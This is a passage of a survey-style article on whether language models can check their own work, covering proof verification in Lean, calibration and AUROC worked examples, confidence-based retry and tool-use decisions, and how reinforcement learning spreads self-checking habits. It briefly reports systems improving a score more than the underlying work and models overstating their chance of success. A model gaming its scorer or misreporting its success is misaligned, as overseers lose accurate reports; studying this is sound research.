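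- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, on machines with about 100 gigabytes of memory, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
- Does it prove that statement and no other? An altered definition or an extra axiom, hidden somewhere in 17 million lines, could make a false proof pass. Volunteers wrote the hypothesis out again in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorems matched.
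- Does it exploit a bug in Lean? The official kernel has had such a bug in the past. Several kernels written by different people therefore checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One of them took 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

A person still has to judge the first question, but only for a statement of a few lines. The kernel checks the rest, so the method scales even when the model's search is long and error-prone.

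The certificate shows that the theorem is true but not why. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the ideas will take years. In MAKER's run of a million moves, a program could also count votes without using any knowledge of the puzzle, but the votes could all have been wrong at once. A kernel that works correctly never accepts an invalid step, however many times a model tries.

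### When the check passes and the answer is wrong

Most tasks have no check as strict as Lean's. On MBPP, Reflexion scored 77.1%, lower than the 80.1% GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues traced this to the tests the model wrote. Among programs that passed all of them, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on a similar set of problems where Reflexion did well. Among programs that failed them, 59% were correct. In Reflexion, a false pass does more harm than a false alarm because it ends the revision at once. After a false alarm, the model may identify the faulty test and leave its code alone.

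A strict check can also check the wrong thing. OpenAI announced a result about the equations of fluid flow with both a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026), which Torres summarises, shows that the two don't correspond, so the fact that Lean accepts the Lean proof is no evidence that the written proof is correct. The Riemann proof avoids this problem only because Alpöge released no written version. Torres also notes that, as of mid-November, for many of the results OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet run the tests behind Buzzard's last two questions.

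When a system revises its work until a score improves, the score can improve more than the work does. CRITIC used an automatic scorer to make ChatGPT's text less toxic. With the scorer's feedback, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would count as toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT judged toxicity itself, the chance rose from 19.2% to 22.3%. But the same scorer supplied the feedback and the final marks, so some of the improvement could come from toxic wording that the scorer misses, and the experiment can't separate this from a real reduction.

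Accurate feedback doesn't help if the model misreads it. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk, took the mug and then went looking for a lamp. The second desk had no lamp, only an alarm clock, a bowl, a mug and two pencils, but the agent concluded that it had found one and tried twice to switch it on. Each time, the game returned a message that nothing happened. Afterwards, the agent wrote a note that the lamp was on the first desk, and its next attempt at the game succeeded in three actions.

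Retrieved text can also be false, because a search engine returns what matches a query, whether or not it is true. CRITIC's search tool took the first page that Google listed and passed on at most 400 characters of it. Once a false sentence is in the context, the model conditions on it just as it would on a true one. An internal signal that the context is corrupted may not help, since the one in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* did not predict wrong answers.

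## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong, and does it act on that?

Tools help most when a model calls them for the answers it would otherwise get wrong. This requires a confidence signal (a number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones) and a mechanism that uses it to decide when to call a tool. The evidence that models have such signals is stronger than the evidence that they use them unprompted.

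### Where confidence figures come from

Researchers get a confidence figure in four main ways:

- They read token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the letter the model picks. For other answers, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".
- They ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage.
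- They sample several answers and measure how many agree, as in self-consistency.
- They train a probe on the model's internal activity, as Yuan and colleagues did.

A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ for the same answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) notes that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better. Stated confidence is also coarse. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Dai in which more than 75% of confidence ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative results.

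### Scoring confidence on ten questions

Suppose a model labels ten statements as true or false and gives its confidence in each answer. Five of the statements are true and five are false, and the model labels four of each kind correctly.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 67% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

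0.7 × |0.95 − 0.857| + 0.3 × |0.80 − 0.667| ≈ 0.105

The model is overconfident by about 10.5 percentage points. Lowering both figures by ten points would cut the error to 1.5 points, but it would give no new information about which answers are wrong. A model that was right 80% of the time and stated 80% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error, yet its stated confidence wouldn't help identify its mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) similarly objects that rescaling a model's confidence afterwards improves calibration without changing the model.

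Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The eight right answers and two wrong ones form 16 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 6 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is (6 + 4)/16 = 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Lowering every confidence figure by ten points leaves the AUROC unchanged.

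A model's stated confidence can separate the problems it will solve from those it won't, yet still be far from its actual success rate. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* tested Gemini 3 Flash by asking for its confidence before it attempted each problem. The AUROC was 0.82, but the calibration error was 46.5 points.

AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task. A capable model makes most of its mistakes where its evidence is weak, so its confidence separates right from wrong more easily. The ratio meta-d′/d′, which comes from psychology, corrects for this. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") gives the ability to tell true statements from false ones:

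d′ = z(share of true statements judged true) − z(share of false statements judged true)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Here, d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.2) ≈ 1.68.

Signal detection theory predicts how well an observer with a given d′ could recognise its own mistakes if it based its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers. Such an observer, with a d′ of 1.68 and high confidence in six of eight right answers, would have high confidence in about 38% of its wrong answers. The model in the example had high confidence in 50% of its wrong answers, as the theory predicts for a d′ of only about 1.21. This lower value is the model's meta-d′, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1.21/1.68, or about 0.72. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is based on all the evidence behind the answers, and a higher ratio means that it is also based on further information.

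Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities, but the two ranges came from different models and tests. They also cite a comparison by Cacioli in which AUROC and the ratio ranked models in opposite orders. The ratio is hard to apply to open-ended answers, so most of the evidence uses calibration or AUROC.

### Testing self-knowledge without asking for it

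Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), which introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), the earlier paper showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

Correctly predicting when it will be wrong doesn't always show that a model has self-knowledge, because some questions look hard to anyone. A model that is less confident on questions about obscure chemistry may only have learned what people find difficult. Its statements about itself may also imitate human writing.

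*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports by adapting experiments in which animals can skip a test they are unsure about. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results are in the context. The aim is to maximise the team's score, so the model should answer the questions it can and pass on the rest.

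Ackerman then compared the decisions with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, controlling for outward signs of difficulty such as topic and length. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the strongest result across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Newer models generally did better. When Ackerman compared decisions with the spread of token probabilities over the possible answers, the best model reached nearly 0.5, so some decisions followed an internal signal of uncertainty.

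But models often relied on misleading cues instead. Several passed on more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better player could have reached alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test again, is told that its answer was wrong and has to give a different one, but it can't see what it answered before. Ackerman compared this with a prompt that said the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answer more often when told to, but at best only about half as often as they should have. None of the simpler explanations tested, such as choosing at random, fit the results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o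 mini.

### Predicting success at coding

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they tried each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

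In another experiment, the models could accept or decline nine coding contracts in a row. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. If p is the probability of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a model should accept only if p is above 0.5. More generally, if a failure costs c times what a success earns, the threshold is c/(1 + c). When failure costs three times as much, for instance, the threshold is 75%.

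The researchers chose contracts that each model could complete about half the time. A model that accepted all of them would earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own success would earn $0.50 per contract. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at recognising which contracts it could complete.

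All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the weak point in this experiment was monitoring rather than control.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to update their estimates after every tool call on a set of real software repairs, with up to 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would complete, but they also gained it slowly on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models were clearly better at recognising success after finishing than after the first step. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best available.

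### Does longer reasoning make confidence more accurate?

Reasoning models did no better than other models in the software test. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha and colleagues found a more direct conflict. Across five experiments with 17 models, long reasoning raised accuracy but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest models were best at telling them apart. Small models also got worse at this after they were trained on large models' written reasoning. However, Liu and colleagues note that all the tasks involved manipulating digits.

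Other results suggest the opposite. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than other models and became more so over the course of a chain of thought. Models without reasoning training also improved when the prompt contained three examples of slow reasoning, on two sets of questions and by all three measures used. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that reinforcement learning and training on reasoning text can improve the calibration of stated confidence.

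The two sets of findings can both be true, because calibration and discrimination are different. In the ten-statement example, suppose reasoning raised accuracy from 80% to 90% while average confidence stayed at 90.5%. The model would look much better calibrated, even if it got no better at spotting its mistakes. This could explain part of the reported improvement in calibration.

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. Its estimates were 6 points too high without reasoning and 21.3 points too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. The model was judging experts' confidence rather than its own, so this is weak evidence about whether it can detect its own errors.

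### Signals inside the model

Probes like the one Yuan and colleagues trained let an outside observer learn about a model's errors. Other experiments test whether the model itself can report on its internal activity.

Liu and colleagues summarise experiments in which researchers gave models example texts, each labelled with a score for a pattern in the model's own internal activity. The models then reported the score for new text more accurately than chance, and in some settings they could shift it on request. This worked for only a small part of the models' activity, and the results depended on how many examples the models saw and how meaningful the pattern was.

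Other researchers added a pattern that represents a particular concept to a model's internal activity. Models could sometimes identify the added concept, but not reliably. Both kinds of experiment show that models have limited access to their own internal states, but neither shows that a model can detect a wrong answer.

### When confidence doesn't change behavior

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* tested nine models. They were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but lower confidence didn't consistently lead to longer reasoning. We might expect it to if the models acted on their doubts. The models in Barkan and colleagues' study did act on their confidence estimates, perhaps because the prompt asked for a decision straight after the estimate.

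The researchers then built a harness that acts on the model's confidence:

1. The model rates its chance of success before solving the problem and its confidence in the answer afterwards.
2. A rule, which the researchers fitted on 100 other problems, decides from the two ratings whether to accept the answer.
3. If it rejects the answer, the model tries again, for up to four attempts. It sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning.
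4. If there are several attempts, a model chooses among them without seeing the confidence ratings.

The harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 difficult questions from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and having a model combine them reached only 53.7%, at almost twice the cost. With the harness, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the group of questions where confidence was lowest and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on the group where it was highest.

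It is less clear how much of the gain came from knowing when to retry. On a sample of 100 questions, a single attempt scored 44.0%, the harness 47.0%, and random retries with the same average number of attempts 45.7%. The margins of error are far too wide to tell these scores apart. The confidence ratings did help identify correct answers. When the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% under random stopping.

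Confidence was also much less useful for choosing among attempts at the same problem. The ratings varied about 5.6 times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem. A model's ratings can therefore indicate fairly well which problems are hard without indicating which of its solutions is right.

### Deciding when to call a tool

An unnecessary tool call costs time and can introduce an error, while a missed call can leave a wrong answer in place. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, present a system called MeCo that tries to improve this choice:

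1. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool, followed by a short explanation.
2. A probe reads the model's internal activity at the "Yes" or "No" and gives it a score. The researchers trained the probe by comparing the model's activity under prompts that called for strong or weak awareness of its limits.
3. A program makes the final decision by comparing the score with a cut-off. "Yes" and "No" have separate cut-offs, which the researchers fitted on labelled examples.

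The table shows how often the decision was right on Metatool, a set of 1,040 requests. The middle column is for a simpler method, which sets a cut-off on the probability of "Yes". The prompts contained no examples or advice on when to use tools.

| Model | Model's own answer | Cut-off on probability of "Yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
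| Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3-8B after extra training | 80.8% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

The large gain for Llama-3-8B suggests that its internal activity held information that wasn't reflected in its answer. But an added component makes the final decision, so MeCo doesn't show that the model can act on this information itself. The gain was smaller, about three points (from 61.9% to 65.0%), when the prompt included reasons for using tools and five examples. Ordinary training on 4,000 examples of tool decisions helped more than the probe did.

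MeCo's tests score only the decision whether to use a tool, not whether the task then succeeds. They also use the same labels for every model, although a model that knows more needs fewer tools. In a related test of when to search for information, GPT-4-turbo scored 84%, below the older GPT-3.5-turbo's 86%. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4-turbo's more recent knowledge, which led it to search less often. The test may therefore have counted sensible decisions not to search as mistakes.

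Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measured unnecessary calls relative to what each model could do alone. They define the tool overuse rate as

overuse = α × β

where α is the share of questions that the model can answer correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions for which it still calls one. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate was 66.2%. It solved about 82% of the problems without tools, which implies that it called a tool on roughly four out of five problems it could have solved alone.

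To reduce this, Qian and colleagues trained models on problems divided into steps. Each step had a label for whether it needed a tool, with a written reason for the label. The tools could run code, search the web or ask the user a question. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate on GSM8K fell to 37.8% and its average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.53 to 0.76, while its accuracy stayed at about 83%. Across the models and the three kinds of task in the training, tool use fell by 24% on average.

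Fewer tool calls sometimes came with better answers. On harder mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 17.3% without tools and 13.3% when it could call them freely. After the training, it scored 22.8% with far fewer calls. But Llama-3.1-8B's rate of tool overuse on these problems hardly changed, and the larger Mistral-Small scored about six points lower than with free tool use.

It is also unclear whether the training taught self-monitoring. GPT-4o helped label the steps based on what language models generally find hard. A model could therefore learn to search for recent facts but not for simple sums, without assessing whether it knows a particular fact. Such a rule would still be useful, but it would fail on questions where the model's abilities differ from the general pattern.

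### Guessing or declining to answer

When no tool is available, a model can act on doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this on a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it guessed wrong instead of declining:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

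The rate is calculated only from the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on the other five has a rate of 100%, even though only 5% of its answers are false. The rate is 0% for a model that declines every question.

A model can have a low rate without knowing when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declined half of them at random, it would get about 30 right and 20 wrong. Its rate would fall from 100% to about 29% (20 wrong answers out of the 70 questions it got wrong or declined), but it would lose 30 right answers. With perfect self-knowledge, it would decline only the 40 questions it would get wrong, so its rate would be zero and it would keep all 60 right answers. The rate therefore has to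 be read together with the number of right answers.

A high rate also doesn't prove that a model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong. As with the coding contracts, if there is no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing is the best policy even when the chance of being right is low. Training can also leave a model with a general tendency to answer. In the Delegate Game, Ackerman found that OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 answered too many questions themselves in almost every condition, and some tended not to defer even to a teammate with a perfect record.

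## Did training models to reason teach them to check themselves?

Training partly explains how readily a model guesses, and it may also affect how readily the model checks its work. The early self-correction experiments changed only the prompt. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write long chains of thought, mainly through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what earned it a reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the systems that made this approach central. Reasoning models like these often write "wait" in the middle of a solution and try something else. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned to catch errors or only to write as if they were checking.

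### How rewarding right answers can produce checking

The method needs problems whose answers can be checked automatically:

1. A program samples several chains of thought for one problem. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used 16 per problem to train a model with a trillion parameters.
2. It compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
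3. It compares each chain's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that every token in an above-average chain becomes more likely, and every token in a below-average chain becomes less likely.

DeepSeek's version of this procedure, called GRPO, scores each chain by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight chains are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right chain gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

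Training a model on its chains of thought that reach right answers can make checking more common, even though nobody demonstrates or rewards checking itself. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its chains, and is right 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. In a simplified version of training, where the model learns to imitate only the chains that ended in right answers, the share that include a check grows to 14% after one round and 56% after six. Setting subgoals could spread in the same way if it led to more right answers.

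The same arithmetic means that training can't amplify checking in a model that never checks. Training can also spread phrases that tend to appear in successful chains but don't help them succeed, because it rewards the whole chain and not just the steps that made it succeed.

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

SCoRe, a 2024 method by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to train models directly to correct their own answers. DeepSeek's approach in early 2025 was less direct. It trained R1-Zero from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, close to the better-known R1's 79.8%.

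During R1-Zero's training, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted a solution in which the model stopped to re-evaluate its steps, and called this an "aha moment". The model may have learned to check its work, or the phrases may have been a by-product of training that had little effect. Reconsidering may also help only on some tasks, or only when the model is unsure.

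Longer answers are weak evidence that a model has learned to check itself. GRPO usually divides the penalty for a wrong chain by the chain's length, so each token in a wrong chain of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a chain of 100. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), researchers who reproduced R1-Zero attributed part of GRPO's effect to a bias towards longer and often wrong answers. They also found similar checking in some base models before any reinforcement learning.

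### Four habits, and where they come from

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same training helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They looked for four behaviors, which in this game might take these forms:

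- **Verification:** the model works out that 30 + 3 is 33 and notes that this is not 32.
- **Backtracking:** it gives up on that approach and tries another.
- **Subgoal setting:** it decides to make 8 first, then multiply by 4.
- **Backward chaining:** it starts from 32, sees that this is 4 × 8, and looks for a way to make 8.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of about the same size, both began with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, as verification and backtracking increased. Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama.

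To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" Llama by briefly training it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Two control versions of Llama, one primed on solutions with an empty chain of thought and the other on solutions with a chain of thought full of placeholder tokens, ended at about 30% to 35%, so room for more tokens was not enough to produce the improvement.

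Priming Llama with wrong solutions worked as well as priming it with right ones, as long as they showed the same habits. Evidently, priming only had to teach the model a way of working that sometimes led to a correct answer, which later training could then reward. Correctness still mattered in that later training, where only right answers earned the main reward.

The experiment provides less evidence that training teaches models to break down tasks. When the priming examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the weakened behaviors persisted when the examples paired it with only backtracking. Countdown may simply reward trial and error. Its answers are also unusually easy to check, because the model only has to compare a result with the target.

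Priming on Countdown could have taught Llama habits that work only in that game, so the researchers also trained it on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text. They selected text that showed the four behaviors and rewrote it as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again caught up with Qwen, while a version trained on similar text without the behaviors improved little.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began with models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. Of 14 models that instead learned from other models' written reasoning, 13 started using it.

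The released intermediate versions of OLMo-3 show when this can happen. The word appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of training and 4.03 times after a second stage whose data included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4.

Counting phrases such as "wait" can miss checking as well as exaggerate it, because a model can check its work without using them. Gandhi's Qwen model could reject an attempt by noting that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high", without writing "wait". Late in training, it often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one after another until it reached the target.

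Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model developed self-verification without human demonstrations. Scale may make this habit easier for a model to discover, but Kou and colleagues' findings suggest that researchers should first count how often the base model already checked its own work.

### Does "wait" mean that something is wrong?

If training taught a model to check itself, the model should react more to mistakes than to correct steps. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error added, and recording whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

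| Beginning of the solution | "Wait" before reinforcement learning | "Wait" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| With an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Without an error | 19.9% | 25.4% |

d′, which measures how well a signal tells two cases apart, rose from 0.77 to 1.29. Using the word more often in both cases would not by itself have raised d′. The increase is good evidence that the training improved error detection, though only for arithmetic slips that the researchers had inserted. The model also raised more false alarms. In versions of OLMo-3 that had first learned from written reasoning, reinforcement learning hardly changed the signal.

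In another experiment, the researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use "wait" often, then trained it with their own version of GRPO. The model stopped using the word while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, so the word itself isn't necessary.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied changes of strategy rather than a single word. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. GPT-4o then read more than a million chains of thought and marked those in which the model dropped one approach for another. It found such shifts in about 6.3% of chains. On MATH-500, chains with a shift were much less accurate:

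| Model | Chains with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Results that pool the three tasks are misleading. About 83% of the smallest model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, where it solved almost nothing with or without them. For crosswords, whether accuracy was higher with or without shifts varied between analyses.

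d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call the shifts generally harmful, but the figures don't establish that. A model has more reason to change course when its first approach is failing, much as people who visit a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. Comparing chains for the same problem cut the smallest model's gap from about 18 points to 8. Even that comparison can't show what would have happened if the model had stuck with a failing approach.

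Shifts also did not become more frequent or reliably more useful as training went on. This is evidence against the simple idea that training produces insight, but the training had little effect, raising accuracy on MATH-500 by only 4 to 8 points. The pair ran the same test on DeepSeek-R1 and again found lower accuracy after a shift. But their figures for how often R1 shifts range from under 0.3% to about 5%, so this result should be given little weight.

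Most of these studies also rely on one language model to label another's behavior. Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. The experts found that the share of sentences containing a real revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training. One judge's labels showed a similar rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's own check, however, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with people's.

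### Prompting a second look

Prompting the smallest model to reconsider did help, mainly on math. After it had answered, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on MATH-500, but by only 0.45 points on crosswords and almost not at all on Rush Hour.

That figure covers all 320,000 answers, not just uncertain ones. To find the uncertain ones, the researchers measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

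H = −Σ p log p

Entropy, averaged over an answer, gives a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. The gains were larger among the fifth of answers with the highest entropy. But changes of strategy that the model made on its own did not reliably help, even on these answers.

The second look corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong, or about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose only because it started low, as with prompted self-correction. At these rates, a second look would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 51%.

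The cue's contribution is also unclear. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that revising an answer without new information is like answering afresh. Sampling another answer in the same way should leave average accuracy unchanged, so something about the second query helped. But the cue told the model to think step by step, which can raise accuracy by itself, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report no second query without that instruction. A second answer also roughly doubles the computation, which might achieve more if used for voting.

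### Several voices in one chain

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reasoning models check themselves by imitating a conversation. It compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models not trained to reason, on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions far more often, and switched more often between points of view. In one chemistry problem, a judge model identified five voices in R1's reasoning, including a skeptic that questioned earlier assumptions. Unlike separate models in a debate, these voices share one context, so each has access to everything the others have written.

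This resemblance could be a matter of style, so Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model trained on R1's output. While the model played Countdown, they strengthened a pattern linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its results more often. Weakening the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The researchers estimate that only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy came through verification, backtracking and the other two habits that Gandhi and colleagues studied. A prompt to change direction may help the model find new combinations without helping it judge the ones it has already tried.

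Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B by rewarding it only for right answers in the correct format, but the conversational habits still increased. By step 120, the model was calling itself "we" and writing remarks such as "Again no luck".

The researchers then primed some models with dialogues and others with monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 38% with dialogue priming and 28% with monologue priming. Llama-3.2-3B scored 40% and 18% after 150 steps. But Qwen with no priming eventually caught up with the dialogue-primed version, so the dialogues sped up Qwen's learning without clearly raising the score it could reach. As in Gandhi and colleagues' study, the main evidence comes from small models playing Countdown.

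### Rewarding the check itself

Rewarding only final answers doesn't ensure that a model learns to judge its work. *REIN* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which the model writes a draft, states whether it is reliable, and earns a reward if that verdict is right. This is meant to prevent "false endorsement", where a model approves a wrong draft. Because the reward depends on the verdict about the whole draft, it doesn't teach the model which step went wrong.

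Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some models only to judge their own solutions. A program labels each solution right or wrong, and the model earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. Every batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Without this balance, a model that solves 90% of its problems could earn 90% of the available reward by approving everything.

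The table compares this with ordinary training on answers. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics tests, and the last column shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answers | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Verdicts | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
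| Qwen2.5-3B | Answers | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdicts | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verdicts | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to produce them, and their solutions were shorter. This is less impressive for the smallest model, because training it to produce solutions had not helped much. Its MATH-500 score with voting was 52.2% before either kind of training, 54.2% after training to produce solutions and 55.2% after training to judge them.

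Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to verify solutions. Results from their two smaller models support this: training on answers barely changed one model's verdicts and made the other's worse. But the same training improved the largest model's verdicts from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training on verdicts did. The gap between the two kinds of training could shrink further in larger models, which they did not test.

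Training on verdicts made a model's checks more useful for choosing among its own solutions. After this training, counting the smallest model's verdicts alongside its votes raised its score on a set of olympiad problems from 25.8% to 27.2%. Before the training, adding its verdicts had slightly lowered the score. Alternating between training on verdicts and training on answers improved all three models' average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training on answers alone, but it took more computation.

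### Finding a better idea and losing it

Even a model that notices a problem and thinks of a better answer may not keep that answer. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 rebus puzzles, which hide a word or phrase in pictures, the arrangement of characters or similar sounds. The study tracked each model's candidate answers, the clues it used and whether the answers fitted the clues. The eleven models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max, were much more capable than those in most of the experiments above.

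Models dropped between 7.7% (GPT-5.5) and 60.2% (Doubao 2.1 Pro, 653 of 1,084) of the better ideas they found. In solutions where a model explicitly recognised a conflict, it made no effective revision 33% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

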